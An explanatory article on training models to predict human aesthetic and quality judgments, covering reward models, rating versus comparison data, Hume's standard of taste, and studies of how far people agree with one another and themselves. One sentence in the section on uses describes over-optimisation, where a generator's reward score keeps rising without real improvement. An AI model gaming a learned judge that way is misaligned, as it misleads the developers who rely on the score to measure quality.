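# Learning human aesthetic and quality judgments from examples and preference data

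## What is being learned, and from what

Learning human aesthetic and quality judgments is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to predict how people will judge things such as photographs, stories, paintings and research proposals. Nobody can fully write down the rules behind these judgments, so the model learns from examples, which are either scores people have given or choices they have made between two items. Developers use its predictions where they would otherwise ask people, especially when training other AI systems.

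Short fiction is a simple example. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in reply to prompts, and readers upvote the ones they like. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories that answered the same prompt but had clearly different numbers of upvotes, then read 50 of the pairs to see how the winners differed from the losers. Many winners had a twist or a good joke, such as a story about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. The losers often felt dry or were hard to follow, like a science-fiction tale with too many characters for its length. Some losers had bad grammar or were incoherent, but these faults weren't typical, so checking for errors would do little to predict the winner. The model has to predict which of two competent stories readers liked more, and random guessing would be right half the time.

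Models learn human judgments mainly from ratings and pairwise comparisons. A rating is a score for one item on its own, such as 7 out of 10. A pairwise comparison records which of two items a judge considered better. Fein and colleagues converted upvotes, which are strictly neither, into comparisons by treating the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. A reward model learns from such judgments to score an item or pick the better of two. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to raise a number called the reward. Developers may use the reward model's scores or choices to train the generator, which is the model that produces the images, texts or ideas being judged.

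A model can judge texts by scoring each one separately or by picking the better of two. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested both methods on creative writing. Seven reward models scored each text separately, and a prediction counted as correct when the preferred text got the higher score. Fourteen general-purpose language models saw both texts together and picked the better one. A model's pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons it gets right on pairs held back from training. Scoring takes less work on a large collection, since a thousand stories need a thousand scores but make 499,500 pairs. A scorer also cannot rank A over B, B over C and C over A, while a model that only picks can. Comparisons can still be used to train a scorer through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. A reward model that gives its judgment as text,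 sometimes after written reasoning, is called a generative judge.

### Whose judgment?

Predicting what people like can mean predicting what one person likes, what a population likes on average, or what qualified judges or a community settle on over time.

Experts in the same field can have opposite preferences. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between two research proposals, 15 times each. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. The scores are the same for every researcher, but the system learns how each researcher weighs them. Some researchers made opposite choices on the same pair, typically when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion. Seven people are too few to show how common such disagreements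 are among specialists.

An average score can hide this kind of conflict. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) contains more than 250,000 pictures with their scores from DPChallenge, a site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. One photograph, entered under the theme "Faceless", had a mean score of 5.46 out of 10 and a variance of 5.27, which is a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Murray and colleagues inferred from the comments that many voters found it funny and that others may have found it rude. A model that predicts 5.46 for this picture matches the average but is far from the scores many voters gave.

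Average ratings are, however, easier to predict than individual ones. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) used 477 paintings that five people had each rated, and their models predicted the mean rating much better than any single rater's. They attribute the gap to noise in individual ratings and too little data per person. Averaging removes much of that noise, but it also removes differences in taste.

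The classic statement of the idea that some judges should count for more than others is the philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume starts from the proverb that there is no disputing about taste, and accepts that beauty lies in the mind of the observer and not in the object. Yet he thinks it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. He argues that objects have qualities fitted to please or displease, and that people differ in how well they detect them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One finds a hint of leather in it, the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, a good critic has this delicacy, together with good sense, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice,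 and the "joint verdict" of such critics is the standard of taste.

Hume also thinks that the effects of fashion, envy and friendship on a work's early reception fade with time, which is why Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years after he pleased Athens. But he accepts that people can disagree without anyone being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can rank those preferences. Differences between countries and periods can be just as innocent. This distinction is useful to someone building a model, because a single score will erase real variety in taste along with disagreement that comes from careless or biased judging.

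Finding the critics is harder, because the definition is circular if we recognise good judges by their liking for good works and good works by their appeal to good judges. Hume replies that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. Ordinary people may also not accept the premise. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful, and then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Most did not think that one of the two had to be correct and the other not. This evidence about people's beliefs does not refute Hume's argument, but a developer who lets experts overrule users should expect many users not to see why.

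Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, cite Hume's joint verdict and treat citations as its scientific counterpart. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a generative judge to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. The delay before citations build up resembles Hume's test of time. But Hume required his judges to have good sense and be free of prejudice, whereas nobody screens citing authors for either, and they cite papers for being useful or famous as well as good. Citations seem to me to reflect the average taste of a specialised population, measured after a delay.

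An invented example shows how the three targets can differ. Six people give each of three stories a score out of 10. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev read for fun, and Eve and Farid are experienced fiction editors.

| Story | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Farid | Mean of all six | Mean of the editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic twist | 5 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | **7.0** | 5.5 |
| Quiet family story | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 | **9.0** |
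| Horror | **9** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Three models could all be perfectly accurate and still pick different stories. A model of Ana's taste should pick the horror story, a model of the average should pick the comic one, and a model of the editors' verdict should pick the family story.

Real readers split in much the same way. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why some studies found that readers preferred AI-written stories to human ones while others found the reverse. They pooled five datasets with 101 readers and fitted a separate model to each reader, using 17 measurable features of the texts. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, put weight on readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, put weight on how themes develop and how feeling rises and falls. The comparison is confounded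 because lay readers and experts mostly judged different texts. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of claims that a model has learned "human preferences" when they don't specify whose preferences it learned.

### From photo sites to reward models

The field developed around websites where people were already scoring one another's work. *Studying Aesthetics in Photographic Images Using a Computational Approach* (Datta, Joshi and colleagues, 2006) used 3,581 pictures downloaded from Photo.net, whose members scored photographs from 1 to 7. The researchers wrote 56 features by hand, such as brightness, colourfulness, colour in the middle third of the frame, and a sharp subject against a blurred background. Many were based on photographers' rules of thumb. A classifier using 15 of these features distinguished pictures scoring above 5.8 from those scoring below 4.2 with about 70% accuracy,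 compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers left out pictures with scores in between because they thought the difference between a 5.0 and a 5.1 was probably noise. This made the test easier than judging photographs across the full range of scores.

Six years later, AVA had about seventy times as many photographs, with an average of 210 votes on each. By then, general-purpose image measurements not designed to measure beauty were already more accurate than the hand-written rules. Neural networks learned their own features, but their advantage varied. Bethi and colleagues found that network features explained 38.5% of the variation in average beauty ratings of abstract paintings, compared with 9% for eleven hand-written features. Both sets of features explained about 28% of the variation in how much people liked the same paintings.

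Language-model developers came to human judgment by a different route, which Lambert traces back through economics in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single number can represent them. That result is the usual justification for reducing human preference to one score. Lambert objects that almost none of the axioms hold here, since people's preferences change over time, depend on how the question is put, and can be circular. The method spread anyway, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a generator's outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the generator is then trained to score well with the reward model. By 2022 OpenAI had written pages of instructions for the people ranking its models'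 answers, and Anthropic was collecting comparisons on an eight-point scale for its early Claude models.

The two lines of work have since been combined. Image generators commonly offer several pictures at once, and each time a user picks one, the developer gains a comparison. In writing, the reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit stories reached 78% pairwise accuracy, against 73% for the best general-purpose model they tried. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, finding the preferred story among four, where guessing gives 25%. Its model reached 75%, and the best existing one 66.3%. People ranked the stories themselves only where four language models strongly disagreed. For the rest, they checked the models' rankings, so high accuracy on this test partly reflects agreement with other language models.

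### Why a learned judgment, and what it is for

A program can check the answers to many mathematics problems, and a test suite can check code. Developers can train a model against such checks without asking anyone's opinion. Lambert gives a contrasting example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. No test can determine which poem is better, or whether an explanation is clear, a tone is kind or a research idea is promising. For these tasks, developers use a learned judgment instead. It helps that people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

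Developers use the resulting model in three ways. The simplest is filtering data, in which the model scores every item in a large collection and the developer keeps the items with high scores. The best-known example is the LAION aesthetics predictor, which selected attractive pictures from a huge web collection for training image generators.

A reward model can also rank a generator's outputs, choosing which of many candidates to show. Fein and colleagues had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with their reward model, and showed readers the top and bottom story for each prompt. Readers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a modest preference given that these were the two stories the model had scored furthest apart.

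The most ambitious use of a learned judge is to train the generator. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a generative judge for training a storytelling model and tests it on 500 pairs judged by expert screenwriters. Tong and colleagues trained a generator of research ideas. It proposes a group of ideas, their citation judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7. This kind of training depends most on the judge's accuracy, because the generator learns from the judge's mistakes as readily as from its correct judgments. The result can be over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after people have stopped seeing any improvement.

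Building a model of human aesthetic or quality judgments has to start with the judges, because people who contradict one another, or themselves, limit how accurate any model can be. The next steps are collecting the judgments and fitting a model to them, which includes deciding whether to predict an average or the judgments of particular people and groups. Testing then has to establish whether the model has learned quality or only something correlated with it, such as length. It is safe to filter, rank or train with the model only after that. Even a good model needs checking again later, because people's standards change and somebody has to decide which changes it should follow.

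## Measuring how far people agree with one another and with themselves

Before training a model, a developer can find out how predictable the judges are by having several people score the same items twice, about a week apart. The first round shows how much the judges disagree, and the second helps show whether they have different tastes or are inconsistent. This matters because a model can learn people's tastes but not random variation in their scores.

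In the invented example, Ana gave the horror story 9 out of 10. The average of all eighteen scores was 6.3. The horror story's scores averaged 0.8 below that and Ana's averaged 0.3 below it, so we would expect her to give the story about 5.2. Her score was 3.8 points higher. If she rereads the story a week later and gives it 9 again, the extra points probably reflect private taste, but if she gives it 5, they were mostly noise.

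### Splitting up the variation

An analysis of variance applies this reasoning to every score at once. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + judge + judge-and-item + noise

The item term is how far an item's average lies above or below the overall average, and its variance measures shared taste. The judge term is how generously a person scores. The judge-and-item term is how much more or less one person consistently likes a particular item than the item and judge terms predict, and its variance measures private taste. Noise is whatever changes when the same person scores the same item again. Separating private taste from noise requires more than one round of scores. A full analysis also allows for judges scoring higher in one session than in the other, but such effects usually account for only a few per cent of the variation.

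Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, applied this method to ratings of facial attractiveness. He summarised the result in a number he called the beholder index, after the saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder:

beholder index = private taste ÷ (private taste + shared taste)

Both quantities are variances, and the index runs from 0, if people's stable preferences were all shared, to 1, if they were all private. In his first experiment, about 30 people scored 77 black-and-white photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then scored them again a week later. Each session began by showing every face for two seconds so that the judges could decide how to use the scale. The estimated variances were 0.72 for faces, 0.69 for combinations of judge and face, 0.27 for judges and 0.39 for noise. The beholder index was therefore 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.72) = 0.49, so private taste mattered about as much as shared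 taste. The sample was modest, and the estimate that faces accounted for 34% of all the variation had a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

Someone who scores every face two points below the average may just use the scale differently, or may really find the faces less attractive. Hönekopp therefore calculated a second version of the index that counts such differences in generosity as private taste, which came to (0.69 + 0.27) ÷ (0.69 + 0.27 + 0.72) = 0.57. In a later experiment, he timed the judges and found that people looked longer at attractive faces, and that judges who gave lower scores overall also tended to look for less time. The correlations were small, between 0.23 and 0.31, but they suggest that low scorers' ratings partly reflect finding the faces less attractive. The distinction hardly matters for a model that only has to rank items, since subtracting two points from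 all of one person's scores doesn't change that person's ranking.

Two correlations give a quick estimate of the beholder index. The correlation between two judges' scores estimates shared taste as a fraction of shared taste, private taste and noise combined. The correlation between a judge's first and second scores estimates shared and private taste together as a fraction of the same total. Dividing the first correlation by the second cancels the total and gives the shared fraction of stable taste. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the index. In Hönekopp's first experiment, the correlations averaged 0.40 between judges and 0.74 within them, so the estimate is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.74 = 0.46, close to the 0.49 from the full analysis.

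### Why high reliability does not show shared taste

Before Hönekopp's paper, psychologists often wrote that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Their evidence was usually a high value of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that estimates how closely the average scores from one panel of judges would match the averages from another panel of the same size. When judges are about equally variable, alpha depends only on the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between two of them, *r*:

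alpha = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With an average correlation of 0.3 between raters, alpha is 0.46 for two raters, 0.81 for ten and 0.96 for fifty. Alpha rises because averaging over more raters cancels out more of their individual tastes and errors, even though the raters agree with one another no better. In Hönekopp's more extreme example, 80 judges correlate at only 0.10 and still reach an alpha of 0.90.

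In real data, average ratings can be consistent even when individuals disagree. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings for a large set of photographs. When the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, the average scores from the two halves correlated at 0.976. But the average correlation between two people was only 0.40, and some pairs had opposite preferences.

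Alpha is still the right statistic for judging whether average scores are reliable. AVA has about 210 votes per photograph, so its averages would have a reliability of 0.98 even if two voters typically correlated at only 0.2. A high alpha therefore doesn't mean that a typical voter would agree with the average.

A low correlation between judges can reflect noise rather than private taste. Hönekopp gives the example of judges whose scores correlate at 0.40 with one another's and also at 0.40 with their own earlier scores. Because these judges agree with themselves no more than with one another, everything stable in their judgments is shared and the rest is noise. Clearer instructions or more judgments per item would be the remedy in that case, and a separate model for each person would gain nothing.

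The extent to which people disagree about a set of items has to be measured, because looking at the items may not reveal it. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* presents two sets of four everyday images that have the same average beauty rating, although the ratings of one set have twice the variance of the other's. Members of the researchers' laboratory did not notice the difference.

### Faces, landscapes, buildings and art

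Hönekopp ran two more experiments to see whether his result depended on the judges and faces he had chosen. In one, he showed Asian, Black and white judges faces from all three groups, expecting private taste to count for more, but the index rose only from 0.49 to 0.56. The other used 100 students and 54 faces and gave an index of 0.44.

The spread of attractiveness among the faces made a much larger difference. When Hönekopp recalculated the index for the half of the faces with middling average scores, it rose to 0.84 on average across the three experiments. For the other half, the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. The gap came almost entirely from shared taste, whose variance was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the others. The variance from private taste was almost the same in both halves, at 0.64 and 0.68.

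The same thing should happen with the items a reward model judges. A picture collection scraped from the web runs from blurred snapshots to professional work, so raters will share much of the variation in their scores. Eight answers from one generator to one prompt are probably all competent, and the choice of the best one will depend much more on who is asked. The repeat study therefore has to use items with the same spread of quality as the ones the model will judge, because a more varied set would overstate agreement.

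In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who rated by their own taste, private taste accounted for 46.5% of the total variation in scores for artworks and shared taste for 15.9%. For faces, private taste accounted for 25.7% and shared taste for 44.7%. Noise accounted for 22.6% for art and 18.2% for faces, so the women were only slightly less consistent about art. They disagreed about art mostly because they had different tastes that lasted at least a week.

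| Study and items | Correlation between judges | Correlation within judges | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, white faces and judges | 0.39–0.40 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Hönekopp, mixed faces and judges | 0.31–0.34 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Hönekopp, 100 students | 0.42–0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Leder and colleagues, faces | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Leder and colleagues, abstract art | 0.19–0.21 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

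The alpha for abstract art was 0.92, which on its own would have suggested strong agreement.

Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and judge how much people in general would like each item. This instruction, which developers might hope would produce more uniform labels, lowered the index from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, but only from 0.74 to 0.68 for artworks. The average scores of the two groups correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for art. The women seem to have had a much clearer idea of which faces other people find attractive than of which abstract paintings other people like.

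*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. A later paper, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, lists the results as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. These numbers look high next to Hönekopp's because an average contains much less noise than one person's ratings. Squaring them roughly estimates the correlation between two individuals, at about 0.7 for faces and 0.1 for artworks.

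Vessel and colleagues also found that people repeated their own earlier ratings about equally well in all four domains, so the low agreement about art doesn't mean that people were guessing. The differences in agreement between people didn't depend on the rating scale either. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports that participants also pressed keys rapidly to keep a favourite image on the screen. Measured by this effort, agreement was again highest for faces, then for landscapes, and very low for architecture and art.

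Nobody is sure why the domains differ. Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgments of them matter more for everyday decisions. In an earlier study, described in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, he proposed that people agree about pictures that mean the same thing to them, and that their preferences for abstract images diverge because those images mean something different to each viewer.

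In later studies, agreement does not divide simply between nature and culture, and the label "art" or "design" is evidently too broad to predict how far people will agree. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching*, fifty people watched short films of dance and of landscapes. Agreement with the rest of the group was between 0.31 and 0.54, so landscape films produced less agreement than landscape photographs had. Some viewers' enjoyment rose as others' fell. *On the beauty of vases* reports higher agreement, 0.64, for the shapes of vases, which are human designs but differ in little except outline.

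The largest samples come from twins. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings by more than 1,500 twins. Stable differences between people, including how generously they rated overall, accounted for 69% of the variation for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The researchers had first removed anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, so an ordinary panel would show more noise than these fairly consistent judges. Identical twins agreed with each other slightly more (0.64) than fraternal twins did (0.60), and both agreed more than unrelated pairs (0.54). That pattern would be hard to explain if private taste were just mislabelled noise.

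Recruiting experts may not raise agreement. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated artworks on terms that critics commonly use, and those who knew more about art agreed with one another no more than the others did. The terms described a work's effect, not its quality, so experts might still agree more than other people about which work is better. None of these studies covered stories or research proposals, so a developer working with either would need to measure agreement for them.

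### How well people repeat themselves

A second score is only useful if the judge doesn't simply remember the first. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) tested how much memory matters. Fifty people used a slider from 1 to 7 to rate the beauty of 75 varied photographs, each paired with a person's name. Later they rated the pictures again, and in a separate round they saw only the names and tried to give the same ratings from memory. When they could see the picture, their two ratings differed with a standard deviation of 0.91 points. When they saw only the name, the standard deviation was 2.37, even when they could pick out the right picture afterwards.

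Pombo and colleagues then estimated what the difference would have been without memory, and got 1.00 instead of 0.91. So memory made people look about 10% more consistent than they were. The effect was far larger when people rated a single image repeatedly, but it stayed near 10% with nine or more items. As long as the pictures were varied, their order had no detectable effect. The researchers also had people rate how squashed an ellipse looked, which has a correct answer. They found a standard deviation of 0.97, so judgments of beauty were no noisier than judgments of a simple shape.

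Those repeats came within one session. Over a week, the correlations in Hönekopp's and Leder's studies were between 0.71 and 0.80. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged from 3 to 99 rank four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite, twice, two weeks apart. The undergraduates were the most stable, with pictures moving by an average of 1.1 places, compared with 1.7 for the elderly group and 2.1 for children aged 3 to 6. Random rankings would have differed by 2.6. This contradicts the stereotype that old people are set in their ways and young adults are fickle, although the age groups were small and the elderly participants came from an earlier study in a different country.

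Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of 0.27 between the two sessions, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. It would make people's preferences look close to random, but pictures moved by only 1.4 places on average across all ages. In a set of eight, a shift of that size would normally go with a correlation of 0.6 or more, so the changes in rank are the safer measure of consistency. The task was also demanding, because each set held eight pictures of the same kind and people had to rank even those they liked almost equally.

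There is little evidence on how stable preferences are over longer periods. Pugach and colleagues found two earlier studies, both about plain geometric shapes. In one, nine adults' preferences correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 over five months. In the other, four adults' preferences among rectangles stayed fairly consistent over about two years. This is too little to show whether a typical person's taste in fiction or photographs lasts for years, and it is no evidence of how a whole community's standards change.

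### Repeated choices about kidneys

Most of this evidence comes from ratings, while many reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied repeated comparisons in detail by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People may be more or less consistent about such choices than about stories or pictures, so the percentages may not apply to judgments of taste. A developer could still copy the design, and would face many of the same difficulties.

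Each session contained 60 pairs and came about two days after the previous one. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results describe the 404 who completed at least three, who were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out earlier.

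For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues found the answer a person gave most often and counted how often that person departed from it. The average rate was between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and higher when different features favoured different patients. If these departures are random, two of a person's answers to the same pair will differ more often than the departure rate, because either one could be the exception. At a departure rate of 20%, two answers will differ 32% of the time, and at 6% they will differ 11% of the time.

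People were less consistent when their priorities, as estimated from their other choices, favored the two patients almost equally. People who took more features into account were also less consistent. To look for changes in the priorities themselves, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time. But 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights, and noisy answers alone would make two such models disagree. The two measures of instability, inconsistent answers and disagreement between models, were indeed correlated, at 0.65.

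The researchers then trained models to predict the choices, and compared the 147 people who were stable on both measures with the 153 who were unstable on both. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For GPT-2, a small language model trained on everybody's choices together, the gap was 5 points, though it was less accurate than the personal models for both groups. For unstable people, the personal models also tended to be less accurate on sessions further from the one that supplied the training data. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions.

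Some of the gap in accuracy was inevitable, since no model can predict random answers, but steady noise would not cause the decline over time. We can't tell from the choices why people changed. The more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what they cared about or that they were getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

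### The highest accuracy a model could reach

Repeated judgments also help estimate the highest accuracy a model can reach. Suppose a person changes 15% of their answers when shown the same pairs again. Assume that each answer has the same probability, *e*, of departing from the person's stable preference, and that these errors are independent. Two answers to the same pair differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.15 gives *e* ≈ 0.08, so even a model that always predicted the person's stable preference would match only about 92% of their answers.

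That is the optimistic case, because people make more errors on hard pairs than on easy ones. Suppose instead that the person is perfectly consistent on 70% of the pairs and answers the other 30% at random. They will still change 15% of their answers, since half of the random answers will differ the second time. But a model can match only half of the random answers, so its ceiling is 85%. A 15% rate of change therefore puts the ceiling between 85% and 92%. If people remember some of their earlier answers, the true ceiling is lower.

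A model that gives everyone the same ranking has an even lower limit on its accuracy. If a typical pair splits people 70 to 30, the model does best by picking the more popular item, which is right for 70% of people. Two people chosen at random would agree on that pair only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The limit comes from disagreement between people, so more training data would not raise it.

The ceiling also depends on how the developer labels the test. On the same 70-to-30 pairs, a model that always picks the more popular item will match the majority choice of five random people 84% of the time, 14 points more often than it would match one person's choice. Fein and colleagues' 78% on Reddit stories was measured against labels that pooled many readers' votes, and the gaps were clear, so the ceiling was probably well above what it would be for one reader's choice between two similar stories.

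For ratings, the ceiling is a correlation. It equals the square root of the share of variation that the model could in principle predict. That share is the correlation between judges for a model that gives everyone the same score, the correlation within judges for a model of one person, and alpha for a model that predicts a panel's average. Hönekopp's first experiment and Leder and colleagues' abstract art give these ceilings:

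| What the model predicts | Faces | Abstract art |
|---|---|---|
| One person's rating, using the same scores for everyone | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| One person's rating, using a model of that person | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| The average rating of 50 people | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Asking each judge twice and averaging the answers removes some of the noise. In Hönekopp's experiments, this raised the typical reliability of a judge's scores from about 0.73 to between 0.85 and 0.89. Averaging does not reduce disagreement that comes from differences in taste. For abstract art, a model can close most of the gap between 0.45 and 0.84 only if it knows whose rating it is predicting.

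## Collecting ratings, comparisons and records of behaviour

Developers can ask people to score items or choose between them, or they can use judgments people have already recorded for their own reasons, such as votes on a website. Each kind of data lacks some information that collecting more of the same kind won't provide.

### Scores or choices

Ratings depend on how each person uses the scale. If generous judges score one set of stories and harsh judges score another, a model will learn that the first set is better. Comparisons remove this problem, because a generous judge and a harsh one who prefer the same story give the same answer.

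But comparisons don't record the size of the gap between two items. In the invented example, the six readers preferred the comic story to the family story by four to two, and to the horror story by the same margin. Yet its average score was 0.5 points above the family story's and 1.5 points above the horror story's. One person's choice gives no idea of the gap, but votes from a large panel give some, because a bigger gap usually produces a more lopsided vote.

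A choice between two items also doesn't show whether either is any good. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, object that annotators usually can't answer "neither", so a choice between two bad paragraphs looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones.

Comparisons are probably quicker to collect than ratings. Bethi and colleagues timed people judging paintings and found that a comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating took 27.3. At those speeds, five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, and five comparisons for each would take 15. But the times come from only five people, who each rated ten paintings and made ten comparisons. Their comparisons also agreed with one another less than their ratings did, contrary to the usual argument that people are more consistent when they compare.

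Bethi and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of label. The model trained on comparisons predicted average ratings less well, although for paintings of recognisable scenes it came within 5–10% once each painting had ten comparisons. The researchers derived the comparisons from the ratings, so the comparisons could only contain less information. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses when its training data records which painting was rated higher but not by how much, and doesn't show whether people's actual choices are better data than their scores.

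For *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team collected ratings and comparisons separately, using images from the same pool of generators. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on quality, which included lighting and texture, and on fidelity, which meant correct structure and no visible artefacts. For the comparisons, annotators chose between two images made from the same prompt. The researchers trained the same kind of vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, on each dataset, then used each of the two resulting reward models to train the image generator.

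The reward model trained on ratings led to images with finer texture and fewer artefacts. Xu and colleagues think this is because a rating shows how good an image is, not just which image is better, as a comparison does. They then used ratings for all the other reward models they built from vision-language models.

Their evidence is example images for three prompts, with no count of how often people preferred one reward model's results. The instructions to annotators differed too. People making comparisons had to put faithfulness to the prompt first, then distortion, then texture, and general appeal last, so some of their choices had nothing to do with beauty. The images are a good reason for a developer to try ratings, but the format of the labels may not have caused the difference in results.

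A developer can also use both ratings and comparisons. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a generative judge on about 48,000 images with individual scores, and then on about 4,000 pairs. They argue that a judge trained on one image at a time may give two good images the same score even though people clearly prefer one of them, and that training on pairs teaches it to separate the two. They still wanted the judge to score images one at a time, because that takes much less computation.

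Training on pairs can also distort the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the better image wins keeps rising as the gap between the two scores grows. A judge rewarded for this probability therefore gains by pushing the better image's score towards 10 and the worse one's towards 0, even after it has ranked them correctly. Two decent images that deserve a 7 and an 8 can end up far apart. Bai and colleagues saw this happen in training, so they switched to a reward that stops growing once the gap passes a small margin.

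Adding the pairs raised the judge's accuracy from 70.1% to 71.2% on one test of generated images and from 65.8% to 67.9% on another. Those figures exclude pairs that the judge scored equally. When Bai and colleagues counted these ties as half right, the gains shrank to 0.7 and 1.1 points. The gains were larger on two tests of edited images, at 3.5 and 5.2 points. Another AI model produced the individual scores and experts calibrated them, so the study is only indirect evidence about human ratings. Still, it suggests that a sensible way to spend a budget for human judges is to have them rate everything once and then compare the items whose scores are close.

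### When a judge's standards shift

A person may use the scale differently at the end of a session than at the start. This is a fast form of preference drift, a change in people's standards over time. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for it in recordings of 50 people who each watched a program learn to play three video games and gave it a continuous score between −1 and 1. Each person did this for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of the other two.

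Ji and Chen suspected that people rating a program's play become stricter as the program improves. In a treasure-hunting game, a viewer might reward wandering around the map at first but penalise it later, when the program should be heading towards a goal. They found that nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different times, but random inconsistency could also explain this.

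To fix this, they convert the scores into comparisons, but only between moments close together in time. They take ten scores in a row, covering about five seconds, and compare each with every other, which gives 45 pairs. They count a pair as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the range. On a scale from −1 to 1 the threshold is 0.1, so 0.30 and 0.36 count as a tie, while 0.30 and 0.50 count as a preference. A rater who is stricter in the eighth minute than in the second no longer produces contradictory data, because no pair includes scores from both minutes.

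Ji and Chen trained a reward model on each person's comparisons and let the program keep learning from it after the person had left. For the 15 people with the best results on a set of cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than training on the raw scores. For all 50 people, it worked slightly worse than the raw scores in the treasure game. A second version, which did best in both groups, labelled each pair with the average vote of the models trained on different people, so an even split counted as no preference.

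The method also worked less well when Ji and Chen dropped the five-second limit and compared moments from anywhere in the session. I find this more convincing evidence of shifting standards than the contradictory scores, because purely random errors would affect nearby moments as much as distant ones.

These were judgments of a player that was improving, so people had a reason to expect more. Someone rating 300 photographs in random order has no such reason, but may still get tired or become harder to please after seeing a few superb pictures. Recording the time and order of every rating takes almost no effort and lets the developer compare only scores that a person gave within a few minutes of each other.

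### Crowds, screened annotators and AI judges
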